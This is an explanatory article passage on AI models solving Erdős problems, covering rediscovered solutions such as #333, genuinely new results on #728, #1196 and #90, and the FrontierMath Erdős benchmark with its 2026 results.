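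Tao's AI contributions wiki is a more systematic record. It warns that the problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, so a bare count of solved problems means little. It also separates AI solutions to problems with no known earlier solution from solutions to problems that people thought were open until an earlier solution surfaced. Unclassified results go on a list marked "pending assessment".

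Contributors move entries when new information turns up. An AI proof of #281 was at first thought to be new. Then somebody found an earlier solution, and contributors moved the proof to the category for rediscoveries. Most corrections are likely to be from new to rediscovered, so a count of new solutions at any time is probably a little too high.

### Were people more careful?

Some people were cautious about claimed solutions even before the end of 2025. On 30 November, Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, told users of a Lean chat forum that Aristotle, an AI system from the startup Harmonic, had proved #124 "all by itself". Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that "before everyone goes crazy", somebody needed to confirm that the Lean statement was right and that the literature didn't already contain a solution. He added that he wasn't criticising the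 site, because it's hard to keep track of the literature.

Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that it answered a question Erdős had asked, but said that the problem was very easy. Aristotle had solved the easier of two versions, which Erdős had posed in two fairly obscure collections in 1997. He had posed the harder one with three co-authors in 1996. Bloom thought the easier version might well have appeared in a mathematical competition. He also warned against reading much into its having been "open for 30 years", since people may not have seriously tried to solve it. He hadn't tried himself, "just writing it on the site and then moving on".

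The "open" label has another weakness besides the one that caused the trouble in October. Even if a problem listed as open is truly unsolved, that may be because nobody has looked at it for decades.

By February 2026, Bloom's point about the literature seemed obvious to some regulars. When a user in Huschenbeth's thread recommended the DeepMind paper on the 700 open problems, Yaël Dillies replied that it was a long way of saying "Thomas Bloom doesn't know every single relevant article that has ever been published".

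### The Christmas proof of #333

Kevin Barreto's Christmas Day announcement about #333 is a better test, because he was an active user of the site and the disclaimer was already in place. According to Quanta Magazine, he and his friend Liam Price had spent December giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. They believed #333 was "the first case of an LLM fully autonomously resolving an Erdős problem" that humans hadn't already resolved.

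The problem concerns a set A of whole numbers with density zero, which means that A's share of the numbers up to N shrinks toward zero as N grows. The problem is whether there is always a much sparser set B, with far fewer than √N members up to N, such that every member of A is a sum of two members of B. The √N threshold is natural because m numbers have at most about m²/2 different pairwise sums, so B would need at least about √(2N) members to produce every number up to N. Since A contains only a small share of those numbers, one might hope that far fewer members would be enough.

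Erdős and Donald Newman had ruled this out in their 1977 paper "Bases for sets of integers". The review reproduced in Zentralblatt MATH's *Publications of (and about) Paul Erdös* describes a theorem about finite sets of n numbers, the largest of which is N. Unless n is quite small, most such sets need a B with more than √N/2 members, and n can still be a tiny fraction of N. Combining sets of this kind at larger and larger scales gives an infinite set of density zero for which no sufficiently sparse B exists, so the answer to #333 is no.

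Neither the paper's title nor its review mentions density zero, so someone searching for the problem's wording could easily have missed the paper. Erdős and Ronald Graham had apparently overlooked it too, according to the site's entry, which a third-party site had copied by 14 January 2026 as *Problem #333*.

After another user pointed out the paper, Barreto admitted the mistake and made a "formal request" that all members of the site put "greater focus on literature search" for problems marked as open. He wrote that he had now "fallen for this twice" and that it was "quite gut-wrenching".

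Aletheia had identified the existing solution more than two weeks before Barreto's post, but Google DeepMind didn't publish the results until January. Posting the reference in the thread straight away would have helped Barreto and Price more than any general warning, because they would probably have chosen another problem.

The disclaimer is also written as if trying to solve a problem takes a lot of work. Bloom asks people to search the literature before "expending significant effort", which is sensible advice for a mathematician who might otherwise lose six months. But pasting a problem into ChatGPT takes very little effort, and a careful literature search may take longer than getting a proof. The disclaimer doesn't tell people who work this way to search before *announcing* a solution, which is when they need to do it.

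Earlier work also surfaced for #897, #1026 and #397, which AI had solved too. Problem #397 is the Chinese selection-test question, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists it among the problems that GPT-5.2 Pro proved.

The changes didn't stop people from announcing rediscoveries as new, but the site was good at correcting them. Barreto posted his proof where people who knew the literature would read it, and he qualified his claim with "to the best of our knowledge". The correction took hours, and there was no public row. But Bloom had also corrected the October claim within hours, so speed alone doesn't show that the new practices made the difference. The comment threads, which Bloom had added before the dispute, probably helped more than the disclaimer.

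### Problems that were unsolved

Barreto and Price kept going, and by 4 January 2026 they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve #728, a question about when certain numbers divide others. This time nobody could find an earlier proof. Barreto used Aristotle to check the argument in Lean, and Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer and one of the site's most active users, posted a version that ChatGPT wrote from the Lean proof.

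Tao called the AI solution to #728 a milestone, with qualifications. He said the AI had worked "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on a first attempt. Users of the site had needed to work out what Erdős meant, and the AI solved the problem in the spirit they had reconstructed. As far as Tao knew, the result wasn't in the literature, although people had found similar results with similar proofs. He noted that for most earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, someone had later found a solution in the literature. Liu describes #728 as an open but minor problem that was solved with known methods.

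There was much better evidence that #1196 was unsolved. Like #164, it concerns the sum of 1/(n log n) over the members of a primitive set, one in which no number divides another. Erdős guessed that the greatest possible sum falls towards 1 as the smallest member grows. Jared Lichtman, who had proved #164 in his doctoral thesis, tried to prove #1196 too. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he "got stuck like everyone else before him".

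Price knew none of this when he gave #1196 to ChatGPT one Monday afternoon. By his account, it produced a proof in about 80 minutes. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets, so he sent this one to Barreto, who helps him find mathematicians willing to check them. In May 2026 the two, together with Lichtman, Tao and others, published a paper on the problem. A leading specialist's failed attempts are far stronger evidence than an "open" label on a website, and a specialist is also much more likely to recognise an old result stated in different terms.

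There was hardly any doubt about #90, the unit distance problem. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs, among n points in the plane, that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number grows only slightly faster than n, and no faster than n^(1+ε) for any ε > 0. Grids of points come close to this limit, and the best proven upper bound, from 1984, was of order n^(4/3). Most mathematicians believed the conjecture.

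On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The model used algebraic number theory to construct sets of points with more unit distances than Erdős thought possible. Nine mathematicians examined the proof and wrote a companion paper. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that if a human had submitted the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". Quanta Magazine reports that within weeks, mathematicians had substantially improved the result, and Bloom and three others had used related techniques to disprove the real-number version of another Erdős conjecture.

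Problem #90 is so famous that nobody needed a disclaimer to judge whether it was open. For #728, people had to search for earlier solutions, and most of the evidence that the solution is new is that they found none.

### The list as a benchmark

Lichtman told Quanta Magazine that in early 2026 AI companies realised Bloom's list "could effectively be a benchmark". Bloom had criticised this use of it. He explains in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the problems differ hugely in difficulty, importance and how much effort people have put into them. A model that solves ten neglected problems may have shown less ability than one that solves a single famous problem. He names #90, #146 and #183 as famous problems that AI has solved.

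Solutions are also hard to count. In May 2026, a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The 353 were the ones volunteers had already written in Lean, and some were separate parts or variants of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine results concerned seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of them (#26, #125, #152 and #846).

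In response, Bloom chose the problems he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 listed as open in August 2026, for the benchmark described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). He included only problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The benchmark has 68 conjectures from 65 numbered problems. Three of the conjectures come from one problem, which is to find the number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The answer must be 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate conjecture. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

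A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A program accepts the submission only if it settles exactly the right statement. The program checks that a proof is correct but can't establish that it is new. The models have no internet access, but Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, gives them an offline collection of mathematics papers dated up to 2022 (476,000 of them, according to *FrontierMath Erdős*). If one of those papers contained a forgotten solution, a model could translate it into Lean and get full marks. The safeguard is that Bloom chose problems that mathematicians have studied closely.

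Solutions published later are easier to handle. Epoch AI lists every conjecture that anyone has solved, so it can leave out those solved before a model's training cutoff and compare models on the rest.

In the first results, published on 1 September 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. It disproved #74 for $218 and proved #126 for $247. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved none, and neither did the two Anthropic models tested, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Astra also settled #1, #548 and #571 in further attempts, many with larger budgets, but these don't count towards its score. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

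Problem #1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The first n powers of two (1, 2, 4 and so on) have this property, and the largest is half of 2^n. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest member is about 22% of 2^n. Erdős conjectured that this percentage can't be made arbitrarily small, and Astra disproved the conjecture.

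By 29 October 2026, the benchmark's web page, also called *FrontierMath Erdős*, counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved, whether by people or by any AI model. Many of the solutions came from a set of 722 manuscripts by an internal OpenAI model, which the company released that month. Liu reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, and that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three and revised fourteen. According to the benchmark's page, all known solutions to the 68 date from after June 2026, so none of the 17 had turned out to be already solved in an older paper.
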